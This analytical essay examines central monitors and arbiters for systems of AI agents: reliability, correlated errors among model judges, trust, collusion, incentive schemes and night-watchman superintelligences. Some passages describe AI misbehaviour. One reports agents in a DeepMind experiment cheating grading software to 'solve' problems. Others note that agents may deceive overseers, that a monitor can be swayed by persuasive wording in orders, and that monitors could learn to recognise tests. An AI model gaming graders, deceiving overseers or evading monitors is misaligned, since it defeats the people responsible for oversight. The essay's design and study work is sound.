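*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) deals with actions outside the computation by treating a workflow as a transaction that either succeeds as a whole or has its effects reversed. It adapts the saga, a database method that divides a long transaction into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and pairs each with a compensating action C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. For example, the compensating action for a purchase is to cancel it. If T₃ fails, the system carries out C₂ and then C₁. Programmers wrote the compensating actions for older sagas in advance, whereas in SagaLLM a language model writes them and the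 system validates them.

SagaLLM keeps three kinds of record. The first describes the current state of items such as orders and bookings. The second logs each operation, including the agent's reasons and how to reverse it. The third is a graph of dependencies, D = {(oᵢ, oⱼ, cᵢⱼ)}, in which operation oⱼ depends on operation oᵢ under condition cᵢⱼ. After a failure, the system uses the graph to find the smallest set of operations it needs to reverse.

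Suppose the firm in the budget case runs its three purchases as one workflow. The parts order and the insurance payment go through first and leave 30 units, so the workers' booking for 35 fails. A simple saga would then request a refund from the insurer and cancel the parts. But suppose SagaLLM has recorded that the parts order depends on the booking, because only those workers can install the parts, and that the insurance does not. SagaLLM then cancels only the parts order, and the balance rises to 70. If the supplier charges a cancellation fee of 2, the balance is 68. The records are consistent again, but the reversal is incomplete because the firm has lost 2 units.

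The firm also loses both the parts and the workers in the rollback because the booking happened to come last, and nobody considered that outcome. An arbiter might have kept the parts and told the scheduling agent to book 30 units' worth of work, as in the first version of this case.

SagaLLM's design also includes a validation agent that might prevent the failure. This agent has access to the full transaction history, the agents' messages and the global state. It examines outputs before the system commits to them, and messages before they reach their recipients. Its checks include whether the agents' information is consistent, whether they agree about their shared state, and whether each step's dependencies are met. It can reject an output, add clarifications to it, or record feedback for later. If the three agents submit their plans together, it can detect the overspend in advance.

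SagaLLM's validator is the closest of these monitors to the omniscient ideal for AI agents. Chang and Geng report that language models working alone often violated linked constraints or failed to recover from disruptions, and that SagaLLM did significantly better. Like Sterling's meta-agent, the validator can reject a combination of plans but needs a further rule to choose between the plans.

Chang and Geng partly justify a separate validator with Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which they take to show that a language model cannot reliably check itself. The theorems are weak support for this claim because they concern what certain formal systems can prove. Experiments measuring how often a model notices its own mistakes would be better evidence.

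### An arbiter that waits for requests

*AGENTREL04-BP01 Implement the arbiter agent pattern for coordinated multi-agent systems*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, takes nearly the opposite approach. Its arbiter acts only when an agent explicitly asks it to resolve a conflict, and then sends its decision to the agents involved. It does not watch the agents' work.

AWS recommends three kinds of policy:

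- For competition over a resource, the arbiter follows an order of priority.
- For conflicting decisions, it compares confidence scores.
- For a violated constraint, it issues instructions to roll back.

The firm stores these policies separately from the arbiter, so it can correct a bad one without reinstalling the software. If the arbiter cannot resolve a conflict, it passes the conflict to a person. AWS also advises firms to track how often conflicts occur, how long decisions take and which pairs of agents clash most, because those pairs would benefit most from better coordination.

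Under synchronous arbitration, an agent calls the arbiter directly and waits for its answer. AWS advises against doing this by default because it creates a bottleneck and reduces the agents' autonomy. It recommends that agents send requests through a messaging service instead, so they can continue with other work. An agent must still hold back the disputed action until the arbiter decides, or the decision may come too late. AWS accepts synchronous calls, and the delay they cause, when a decision is needed immediately.

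The first kind of policy would settle the budget case if the firm ranked the three purchases. Confidence scores are a weaker basis for a ruling because an agent can be confident and wrong. In Kota's experiment, weighting votes by confidence barely improved accuracy.

The larger weakness is that the arbiter depends on the agents to notice and report conflicts. In the budget case, each agent's record shows money left, so none has a reason to ask for help. If the payment system rejected the last purchase, the scheduling agent would discover the conflict, but by then the other two would have spent their money. An agent that benefits from a conflict may also stay silent. The retailer's stock agent, for example, would be unlikely to request a ruling on its $9,999 orders.

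### What developers have tested

The table compares the systems on the two powers that go beyond observation.

| System | Checks agents' states against one another | Decides between conflicting agents | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent room | Compares each person's beliefs and goals with its own information | Described as an arbiter, but has no rule for it | Response time in a demonstration |
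| Sentinel Agents | Proposed for detecting collusion, but not tested | Restricts suspicious agents | Attack detection and speed |
| SupervisorAgent | Reviews their joint history only for inefficiency | No | Task success, tokens and time |
| COCO | No | No | Task success and time |
| SagaLLM | Yes | Rejects or reverses steps | Consistency, validation and recovery |
| AWS's arbiter | No | Yes, by policies set in advance | None |

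Most of the recent monitors read messages, outputs or action logs. Only SagaLLM is designed to check broadly whether several agents' states are consistent with one another. The results are rarely about the monitors' rulings. COCO improved agents' task success, SupervisorAgent mainly made agents cheaper to run, and the Sentinel prototype detected attacks. SagaLLM's reported gains in consistency are the most relevant, but a system can satisfy every constraint and still drop the wrong purchase.

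A direct test of arbitration would give the monitor the owner's priorities and a set of conflicts between agents, then compare its rulings with the correct ones. It would also include cases with no conflict, and cases that the priorities do not settle, which the monitor should refer to a person. Researchers could then measure how many conflicts the monitor finds and how many it decides correctly, instead of inferring both from whether the agents finish their tasks.

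## The monitor as a single point of failure

The objection that a monitor is a single point of failure covers three problems: the monitor can stop, fall behind, or make mistakes. These need different remedies. A spare copy can take over from a monitor that has stopped. It does not make an overloaded monitor faster, and if it runs on the same model, it is likely to repeat the first monitor's mistakes.

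### When the monitor stops

Suppose the payment system in the budget case releases money only with the monitor's approval, and the monitor crashes. The firm can block all payments until the monitor is running again, which protects the budget but may leave the insurance bill unpaid. It can let payments through unchecked so the agents can keep working, but then they can overspend again. It can also set different rules for different actions, for example by letting agents read files and draft orders while payments wait.

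Leases offer a middle course. Lampson (1996), in *How to Build a Highly Available System Using Consensus*, defines a lease as a lock that times out. The process that holds it has sole control of a resource until a set time. The monitor could lease 40 units to the buying agent and 30 to each of the other two until noon. If it crashes at eleven, the agents can keep spending for an hour without any risk to the limit of 100, but they have to stop at noon.

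Short leases limit how long the agents work unwatched after the monitor crashes and how long a crashed agent's share of the money stays locked, but the monitor has to renew them often. The clocks must also agree to within a known margin. A lease prevents only the conflicts that the monitor can rule out by dividing something in advance, so it would not stop the buying agent from ordering the wrong parts.

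### Running several copies

A monitor that works 99% of the time is down for 3.65 days a year. Suppose the firm runs three copies, any two of which can act as the monitor. If each copy works 99% of the time and they fail independently, the probability that at least two are working is

0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 ≈ 0.9997.

The group is therefore available 99.97% of the time and down for about 2.6 hours a year. With five copies, any three of which can act, it is down for about five minutes a year.

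Letting any single copy act alone would reduce downtime further, but two copies that lost contact might then give conflicting rulings. *The dangers of the Single Global Process* adds that routine software updates can look like a network failure. When contact returns, a standard Erlang registry by default discards one of the duplicate processes at random. If the duplicates were monitors that had each approved purchases, the remaining one might have no record of the other's approvals.

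A majority rule prevents this because, as Lampson points out, any two majorities of the same group overlap, so two separated parts of the group cannot both have one. Tolerating f crashes takes 2f + 1 copies, because the f + 1 that remain are still a majority. That means three copies for one crash and five for two. With 2f copies, f crashes leave half the group, and the remaining copies cannot detect whether the other half has crashed or is still running and making different decisions. If copies may also send false information, designers need different protocols.

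The copies must also hold the same records so that a surviving copy can take over if another fails. The standard method is state machine replication. Schneider's 1990 tutorial, *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, gives its conditions. The program must be deterministic, meaning that the same requests in the same order always produce the same outputs. All copies must start in the same state, and every working copy must receive every request and process the requests in the same order.

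The order of requests matters in the budget case. Suppose the rule is first come, first served. A copy of the monitor that receives the parts purchase, then the workers' booking, then the insurance payment approves the first two and refuses the insurance. A copy that receives them in reverse approves the insurance and the workers and refuses the parts. Both followed the rule, but their records now differ. Copies can safely process requests in different orders only if the order does not affect the outcome, as with two purchases that together fit within the budget.

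Language models complicate this because the same prompt can produce different rulings. Schneider deals with a similar problem in a program that adjusts a machine according to a sensor. Copies of the program could get different values if each read the sensor itself, so a separate process reads it and sends the value to every copy as a request. A firm can likewise ask the language model for a ruling once and send that ruling to every copy. The copies then agree on the balance and on past rulings, but they still rely on a single judgement from the model.

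### When the copies fail together

The 99.97% figure depends on the copies failing independently. Schneider bases that assumption on the physical and electrical isolation of the processors. Isolation does not help if all three copies receive the same faulty update or call the same model provider during an outage.

Suppose each copy is still down 1% of the time, but a tenth of that downtime comes from a cause that stops all three at once. The shared cause alone stops the monitor for 8.8 hours a year. Independent failures bring the total to about 10.9 hours, up from 2.6 when all failures were independent, and availability falls to 99.88%. Adding more copies cannot bring the total below 8.8 hours. If every failure had a shared cause, the three copies would be down for 3.65 days a year, the same as a single monitor.

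### When the monitor falls behind

A working monitor becomes a bottleneck before it reaches full capacity. In the standard single-queue model, cases arrive at random at an average rate λ, and the monitor handles them at an average rate μ, with handling times that also vary at random. As long as λ is below μ, a case spends an average time of 1/(μ − λ) waiting and being handled.

| Arrivals per second | Average time in the system, if the monitor handles 10 per second |
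|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 seconds |
| 9.5 | 2 seconds |
| 9.9 | 10 seconds |

Raising arrivals by 19%, from 8 to 9.5 cases per second, quadruples the delay. Other software may also mistake a slow monitor for a crashed one. *The dangers of the Single Global Process* notes that a machine can be cut off because it responds too slowly to health checks. Restarting the monitor then makes the delay worse. At 9.5 cases per second, a one-minute restart creates a backlog of 570 cases. The monitor has spare capacity for only half a case per second, so it needs about 19 minutes to clear the backlog.

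The copies in the previous design do not help, because each of them processes every request. The firm needs to speed up the monitor, give it less to do, or divide the work. With 1,000 agents, comparing every pair takes 499,500 checks, or nearly 14 hours at ten per second. Ten monitors that each handled 100 agents would need only 49,500 checks in total and could finish in just over eight minutes. But they would never compare agents from different groups, which leaves out 90% of the pairs.

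Changing what the monitor checks can be more effective than dividing up the checking. To enforce a shared budget, for example, the monitor can compare each purchase with the remaining balance instead of comparing the agents with one another. A thousand purchases then require a thousand checks, and no pair of agents is left out.

### When the monitor is wrong

A monitor can classify nearly every message correctly and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the agents send 100,000 messages, of which 10 contain a real problem. A monitor that catches 90% of problems and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. At two minutes per alarm, a person would need about 34 hours to review them all.

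The assumed 1% is low compared with the roughly 11% that Gosmar and Dahl's best detector reached in a deliberately difficult test. For half the alarms to be real in this example, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 9 harmless messages in 100,000.

A second monitor could re-examine the flagged messages. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 8 true alarms and 10 false ones would remain. But a second copy of the same model, given the same message and instructions, is likely to make many of the same mistakes. If both always gave the same answer, all 1,000 false alarms would remain. An identical copy can take over when the monitor crashes, but a second monitor can correct the first one's errors only if its answers can differ.

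### Correlated errors between models

Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

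Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a task close to a consistency monitor's job. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had given. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with the formula

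effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. If r is 0, all k votes count in full. If r is 1, the whole panel is worth one vote. Kohli measured an r of 0.391, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 2.6.

Kohli repeated the test on three other tasks and calculated how accurate the panel would have been if the judges' errors had been independent.

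| Task | Best single judge | Majority of nine judges | Predicted majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first collection | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second collection | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

A firm cannot always use the best judge, because identifying it requires cases with known answers. The more serious problem for a monitor is that agreement among judges gives false reassurance. On the first collection, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas judges who erred independently would have been wrong on roughly 0.02%. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, and about half of their mistakes on those pairs were reports of a contradiction where most people saw none. A panel of such monitors would sometimes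 be unanimous in raising a false alarm.

Some of these errors are debatable, since people also disagreed about many of the sentences. But even for sentences where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the panel was worth only about 2.7 votes.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a stronger correlation among more recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two answers was better in 400 cases. They were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the same formula, the three were worth about 1.4 independent votes. Their majority was right 93.3% of the time, compared with about 98% for three independent judges of the same average accuracy.

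Adding weaker models gives more independent votes but not always better decisions. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, which raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. On the 400 cases, this panel was right 91.5% of the time, which was less often than the three leading models alone. On 300 cases about safety, it scored 71.3%, against 68.0% for those three. The researchers recommend using a small set of cases with trusted answers to measure the judges' accuracy and shared mistakes before choosing a voting method.

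The same pattern appears in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)*, where a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but when models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

### What voting can still correct

Correlated errors reduce the benefit of voting without always removing it. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote versions of the same program. AI coding agents produced 48 versions that passed an initial screening, and the researchers ran each on a million test cases. At least two versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Majority voting among three versions still reduced the average number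 of failures from 387 to 131.

The vote mostly removed unusual failures. The worst single version failed 10,469 times, compared with 419 times for the worst group of three. Mistakes common to many versions remained. In the most frequent one, the program calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Other failures came from an ambiguity in the instructions. Monitors that share an ambiguous rule could all misread it in the same way.

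Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured the benefit of voting across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among three or five programs achieved only 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the share fell below 30%. The study tested programs rather than rulings, but its results suggest that using different models is worthwhile as long as the firm does not treat their votes as independent.

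A monitor can also make the same errors as the agents it checks. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading others overrated those less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company. A firm should therefore test its monitor on mistakes its own agents make.

### Shared components in distributed designs

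Defenders of a central monitor can reply that removing it still leaves other single points of failure, since the agents may share a log, a network and a model provider. *The dangers of the Single Global Process* offers some support, since one of its remedies for duplicate processes is an external store that every machine consults.

The reply is correct, but a central monitor usually depends on the same components. Suppose the agents need a log and a network that are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently. The agents then have 17.5 hours of downtime a year. If they also need a monitor that is available 99% of the time, downtime rises to 4.4 days. With three copies of the monitor that fail independently, it falls to about 20 hours. The objection that the monitor might crash is therefore weak if the firm pays for copies and keeps their failures largely independent.

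Copies of the monitor protect much less against wrong rulings than against outages. A log only has to store entries in the right order, so exact copies of it are useful, and agents usually notice when it stops. A monitor that misunderstands a rule keeps issuing rulings, and every agent may follow them. A distributed design reduces this risk only if its members make different mistakes. Ten agents that check one another but run on the same model share that model's blind spots, and using models from several companies would remove only some of them. Either design can also include ordinary software that doesn't depend on a model's judgement, such as a check that rejects any payment above the balance.

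## Trusting the monitor, and who checks it

A monitor that never crashes and rarely errs can still favour one of the agents, sell what it learns or quietly stop checking. Security engineers call an outsider on whom several parties rely in this way a trusted third party. Agents and owners who accept a monitor's rulings must believe four things about it:

- It is honest, so it reports what it finds and applies the rules it claims to apply.
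- It is competent, so it notices real conflicts and decides them correctly.
- It is discreet, so it doesn't pass one party's information to another.
- It has no stake, so it gains nothing by ruling for one side.

Owners can test a monitor's competence on disputes with known answers, and they can check its contracts and payments for any stake in the disputes it settles. Honesty is harder to establish, because a monitor that rules fairly on small cases may still cheat on a large one. A leak of confidential information may leave no trace. If the monitor tells a supplier the highest price a buying agent would accept, all its rulings can still be correct, and the buying agent's firm notices only that its parts have become more expensive.

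Within one firm, the monitor must have no stake apart from the firm's. If the agents belong to different firms, each owner must believe all four things about a monitor that somebody else may have chosen.

### The cost of assuming a trusted party

Szabo (2001), in *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes*, argues that designers who assume a trusted third party only move their security problem elsewhere. The essay concerns security protocols, the rules by which computers exchange messages safely. If a designer can't prevent some kind of fraud, adding a third party that everyone trusts makes the protocol work in theory. In practice, somebody has to make that party trustworthy, with staff, audits and legal safeguards.

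Szabo had helped to build a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the identity of websites and their users. The designers of web encryption had assumed one would exist. According to Szabo, the most popular authority, Verisign, charged several hundred dollars for a certificate, while the encryption software cost users only a few dollars. The authority's identity checks were also much more exposed to attack than the encryption. Because every secure website needed a certificate, the authorities decided who could take part.

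Those prices date from the early 2000s, but a monitor has the same kind of hidden cost. A firm might install one in an afternoon, but protecting the monitor's records, testing its rulings and paying people to hear appeals could cost far more than the installation.

Szabo supports a proposal by Alan Karp, Mark Miller and others to replace the verb "trusts" with "is vulnerable to". "The agents trust the monitor" becomes "the agents are vulnerable to the monitor", which makes it natural to ask what the monitor could do to them. Szabo accepts that the substitution is wrong for well-informed trust, such as trust in armour that has passed thorough tests. A monitor can also earn this kind of trust, but only for properties its owners can test.

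None of this proves that a trusted party always costs too much. Szabo thinks the economy depends on existing ones, such as Visa, and advises designers to leave a small weakness alone if nobody is likely to exploit it. If they need a third party, they should list what it has to do and the costs and risks of each task. They can then look for simpler parties, or for mathematical methods to do part of the job.

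Szabo also recommends remote attestation, in which secure hardware proves to outsiders which program a server is running. They still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, but they rely much less on the server's operator. For a language-model monitor, attestation could prove which model and instructions are in use, but not how the model will rule.

### Anderson's three requirements

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, dealt with a similar problem for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The operating system had to keep their data apart, but a hostile user who could write programs might use one to disable its controls. The remedy was a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a user or program to reach data against a set of permissions. It has to meet three requirements:

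- It is always invoked, so no attempt can go around it.
- It is tamper-proof, so nobody can alter the component or its permissions without authority.
- It is small enough to verify, so people can analyse and test it completely.

The software around a language-model monitor can ensure that the monitor is always invoked. If the payment system rejects every payment without the monitor's approval, the buying agent can't avoid the monitor. The guarantee covers only actions that pass through such software, so it doesn't cover agents that coordinate through an unknown message board. Gosmar and Dahl's Sentinel prototype would not meet the requirement to be always invoked, because it monitors messages without holding them back.

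Protecting the monitor from tampering is harder. A firm can lock the model's files and instructions, but the model has to read what the agents write, and that text can change how it behaves. If an order includes "the finance director has already approved this", the model may treat the order as approved. A conventional reference monitor also receives requests from untrusted users, but it only checks them against its permissions, so persuasive wording has no effect.

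A large language model clearly fails the last requirement. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that researchers can interpret only in part, so they have to rely on tests. Anderson explains why tests are not enough by describing "tiger teams" that try to break into a system. A team that succeeds has found a flaw, but a team's failure doesn't show how secure the system is, and the result depends heavily on the team's skill. Anderson adds that no known tiger team had yet failed.

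A firm can get around part of this by dividing the job. A short program releases money and enforces fixed limits, much as Sterling's meta-agent does, while the language model can only refuse or delay payments that the program would allow. If an agent deceives the model, or the model is faulty, spending still can't exceed the limits, though a faulty model can block payments. But the program can't determine whether a company the firm last used two years ago counts as a "new supplier". For rulings like this, the parties still depend on the language model, which nobody can verify.

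### The regress argument

Even a well-protected monitor raises the question of who checks it. The argument that this question has no end can be set out in three premises:

1. Every agent needs a monitor.
2. A monitor is an agent.
3. No agent can be its own monitor.

The monitor therefore needs a second monitor, which needs a third, and so on.

A finite group of agents can satisfy all three premises if some of its members check one another in a circle, so the premises don't require an endless series of monitors. If we start with any agent in a group of ten and move to its monitor, then to that monitor's monitor, and so on, within ten steps we must return to an agent we have already visited, because the group has no others. The premises do rule out a single monitor that checks everyone and that nobody checks, which is how people usually imagine a "God process".

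Defenders of a single monitor can reject the first premise, since an agent's need for supervision depends on what it can do and how hard it is to verify. A 200-line spending-limit program that several engineers have read needs less supervision than an agent with a web browser. The amount of checking can also shrink at each level. Suppose the monitor examines 10,000 actions a week, a second checker re-examines a random 5% of them (500), and a third re-examines 5% of those (25). Even an endless series of such checkers would add fewer than 527 checks a week.

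An endless chain of checkers need not require much work, but it leaves some risk at every level. If the monitor rules dishonestly on one of the 10,000 actions in each week, the 5% sample includes that action only about one week in twenty.

The chain can also end with people. This gives up the first premise too, because people are agents, but there is a good reason to do so when the person owns the firm. The owner bears the loss when the monitor misuses the firm's money, and has the authority to accept that risk. When several firms share a monitor, no owner can accept the risk for the others.

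The person at the end of the chain also has to pay attention. Clark's newsletter *Import AI 472* (September 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematics problems. One agent found a way to cheat the grading software, and within 27 minutes, agents using the trick had "solved" all 34 remaining problems. About a quarter of the agents refused to cheat and objected, some by filing reports, but nobody was watching the reporting channel.

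Agents can check each other in a circle without rejecting any of the three premises. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed an arrangement in which B monitors A, C monitors B's monitoring, and A monitors C's. Its weakness is collusion. Suppose C catches B neglecting its work. If C reports it, B would be fined 10 units and C would earn 3, so both are better off if B pays C 5 to stay silent. A reward above 10 would prevent this deal, but B and C could then stage offences and share the profit.

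Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, analyses chains of guardians who have no ethical motives and can make such deals with their neighbours. Under these assumptions, monitoring is impossible unless rewards or punishments are unbounded. An AI monitor successfully trained to be honest would not fit the first assumption. The result therefore applies when that training has failed, which is also when the firm most needs the checks to work.

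### Why the owner cannot simply look

An owner who read everything the monitor reads would not have to take its word for anything. In January 2026, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argued that this is rarely practical. In a principal-agent problem, one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) that has information the principal lacks and may have different aims. The principal can be a person or a supervising AI. Rauba and colleagues argue in two premises that such hidden information exists in systems of AI agents:

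- **P1:** Agents receive information specific to their tasks, and it does not automatically reach the principal or the other agents.
- **P2:** Full observation is costly, because the agents would have to expose every intermediate step and the principal would have to process it all.
- **C1:** The principal therefore fails to observe some task-relevant information at the time.

P1 is hard to dispute, since it nearly follows from what delegation means. Rauba and colleagues defend P2 separately for people and for language models. A person can't rely on a model's activations or written reasoning to reveal why it acted, and checking the work may take longer than doing it. A supervising model can read for longer than a person, but if each agent fills a context as large as the supervisor's, the supervisor can't fit two agents' contexts into its own at once. It could read them in turn, but models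 tend to lose information in long texts.

The conclusion needs one more premise, because under P2 full observation takes a lot of resources but is still possible, so a principal could choose to do it. Rauba and colleagues answer that a principal that processed everything would have no reason to delegate. This argument works well for an orchestrator, which delegates to save effort, but is weaker for a monitor, whose whole job is to observe and which a firm can give far more computing power than it gives any one agent.

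Hidden information does little harm if the agents share the principal's aims and report truthfully. Rauba and colleagues therefore add conflicting goals as a second condition, and cite evidence that AI agents can deceive those who oversee them. Goals can also conflict without deception, as they do for the retailer's stock and cash agents.

If both conditions hold, Rauba and colleagues think designers should use economists' remedies, such as screening agents before use and rewarding them for results. They acknowledge the objection that these remedies assume rational agents, but reply that the assumption may fit AI agents better than people because developers train AI agents to optimise an objective. However, an agent may not pursue the objective its developers trained it on, and promising a model a bonus after training may have no effect.

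The analysis also applies to the firm's relationship with a central monitor. By reading every agent's context, the monitor reduces the information gap between the agents and their supervisor, but the firm must now supervise a monitor that has more information than anyone in the firm. The firm can't tell before installing the monitor whether it is honest, which economists call adverse selection, or afterwards whether it is checking the agents' work or approving everything unread, which they call moral hazard.

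### Testing the monitor with arranged lapses

*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) offers a way to motivate a monitor whose work nobody can observe. Ann owns a restaurant and employs Bob to compare the money in the till with the day's bills. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, he can make that report without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but he has no reason to count either.

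In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the others only if he reports none. Bob can't be sure of his pay unless he counts. Airport security services similarly add images of bombs to inspectors' X-ray screens. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small tasks, sometimes includes images whose quality is already known.

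Rahman's 2010 draft of the article works out the payments for a worker and a monitor. In a small numerical case, suppose that:

- checking a task costs the monitor 1 unit, and a check always reveals whether the worker did the task;
- the firm secretly tells the worker to neglect 10% of tasks, chosen at random, and the worker follows all its instructions;
- the monitor doesn't learn of these instructions;
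- the monitor cares only about its average pay minus the cost of checking;
- the firm always pays as promised.

If μ is the share of tasks that the firm tells the worker to do, under Rahman's formula the monitor earns 1/μ for correctly reporting "done" and 1/(1 − μ) for correctly reporting "neglected". With μ = 0.9, these payments are about 1.11 and 10 units. The monitor gets nothing for a report that doesn't match the instruction.

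| What the monitor does | Average pay per task | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks and reports the truth | 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Doesn't check, always reports "done" | 0.9 × 1.11 = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Doesn't check, always reports "neglected" | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 0 | 1 |

At these payments, the monitor earns the same whether or not it checks. If the firm raises both payments by 10%, the monitor nets 1.2 per task by checking and 1.1 by not checking, so it does best by checking and telling the truth. With a fixed payment of 2 for any report, it would net 1 by checking and 2 by not checking.

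The firm needs no second monitor, because it already knows the answer to its question. Rahman also considers a monitor that departs from its instructions in a way nobody can detect. If no test can distinguish its reports from those of an obedient monitor, the firm still learns everything it wanted to know about the workers. For example, the monitor might verify deliveries from photographs instead of visiting the warehouse. The firm loses nothing if the reports are just as accurate whatever the workers do.

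This case assumes that the worker never fails by accident, which is unrealistic for AI agents. Suppose it fails by accident on 5% of the tasks it was told to do. A monitor that honestly reports such a failure gets nothing, because the firm expected "done". The monitor still does best by reporting every failure it finds, since it can't tell the accidental ones from the arranged ones. Its average pay for checking falls from 2 to 1.95, so the firm must raise both payments by at least 5.3%, and the 10% increase is enough to cover this.

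Other limits are more serious. As arranged lapses become rarer, the payment for catching them grows without bound. If the firm arranges them on 1% of tasks, the payment is 100 units for each one caught. The firm also loses the neglected work, although Rahman points out that the worker could instead do something harmless, such as changing the colour of his socks. For a consistency monitor, the firm could plant a false figure in a test record, much as Zhang, Yu and colleagues planted conflicts in company documents.

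The method also depends on secrecy. Rahman acknowledges that it fails if the worker tells the monitor what the instruction was. A truly omniscient monitor could read the instruction directly in the worker's context and give the right answer without checking the work. To test the monitor, the firm therefore has to hide something from it, either part of an agent's state or a fault the firm plants outside the agents.

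It is also unclear what would replace payment for an AI monitor. A firm could use the test results to choose which monitor to keep, or the monitor's developers could use them in training. Either approach might favour monitors that have learned to recognise tests, unless the arranged lapses look just like real ones.

The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz earlier proposed giving the monitor the firm's profits so that it has a reason to watch the workers. Rahman objects that a monitor who pays the workers with its own money gains by denying that they worked. A trusted monitor should not have this kind of stake in what it reports.

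The watched agents may also be able to pressure the monitor. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, examine a case in which the watched agent can threaten to retaliate. If the principal acts on every report, the agent can tell from the principal's reaction that the monitor has reported it, which makes the threat effective. An AI monitor would face this problem if, for example, an agent it watched controlled the monitor's computing budget.

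### Secrets and power in one place

A monitor that reads every agent's context holds everyone's secrets, so an attacker who breaks into it gets them all instead of just one agent's. Anderson warned that concentrating data and control in one computer made it a "uniquely attractive target". Suppose the buying agent would pay up to 50 units for a batch of parts and the supplier's agent would accept 35. The monitor has both figures, and whichever side obtains the other's can keep almost all of the 15-unit difference.

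The monitor's rulings can reveal secrets even if it never discloses them directly. When it tells the scheduling agent in the budget case that only 30 units remain, the agent can work out that the others have taken 70. This is harmless inside one firm, but competitors who shared a monitor might use such rulings to estimate each other's spending.

If the monitor sees everything, makes the rulings and controls the payment system, whoever controls it can favour their own agents and remove the evidence from its records. The agents' owners can limit this by dividing the tasks among different parties. They can keep the power to change the rules, have a separate program enforce the rulings, and have every ruling copied to each owner as soon as the monitor makes it. They can also give the monitor only the figures it needs instead of the agents' full contexts. Each measure makes the monitor easier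 to trust by making it less like the omniscient ideal.

### A night watchman for a whole society

Some writers have proposed having an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, monitor an entire society. The idea takes its name from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "night-watchman state", a government that protects people from violence and theft, enforces contracts and does little else.

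*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, the earlier of two such proposals, proposes a superintelligence that would keep the peace on Earth. The author expects the arrival of the first superintelligence to be dangerous even if developers can make AI systems do what they intend. Small groups might make biological weapons, or a country falling behind might start a war. Leading powers such as the United States and China would therefore agree to build a watchman that prevents invasions, large biological attacks and the creation of rival superintelligences it can't control. It would leave ordinary crime to national governments.

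In August 2026, Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) extended the idea to space. Every probe that leaves the solar system to found a colony would have to carry a watchman. The research organisation's main reason is distance. If one colony conquered another galaxy, its neighbours might take millions of years to learn of it and respond, so punishment would come too late. Forethought is most concerned about three harms that a single star system could cause:

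- It might use up vast resources in a race to claim more territory.
- It might trigger a physical process that destroys everything around it, if physics allows one.
- It might create suffering on an astronomical scale.

The watchman would stay more powerful than anyone else in its colony, check how the inhabitants used computers and large industrial sites, and make sure every departing probe carried a copy of the watchman. It could also enforce agreements between distant colonies, which might otherwise be unable to tell whether the other was keeping its promises.

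Forethought wants each watchman to work with "100% reliability", which a footnote defines as an expected number of failures far below one across all civilisations and the whole future. The proposal mentions billions of galaxies with millions of star systems each, which makes at least 10¹⁵ systems. To keep the expected number of failures below 0.01, each watchman's chance of ever failing would have to be less than 1 in 10¹⁷.

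One objection is that a watchman nobody can overpower might lock in its rules permanently. Forethought accepts that this would be a lock-in and that bad rules could block moral and social progress. It proposes settling the rules only after long reflection, keeping them few, and letting legitimate authorities update them. It also argues that the alternatives, such as a single AI that makes every important decision, would lock in more. The earlier proposal similarly limits its watchman to keeping the peace and would let the major powers amend its duties or retire it by consensus.

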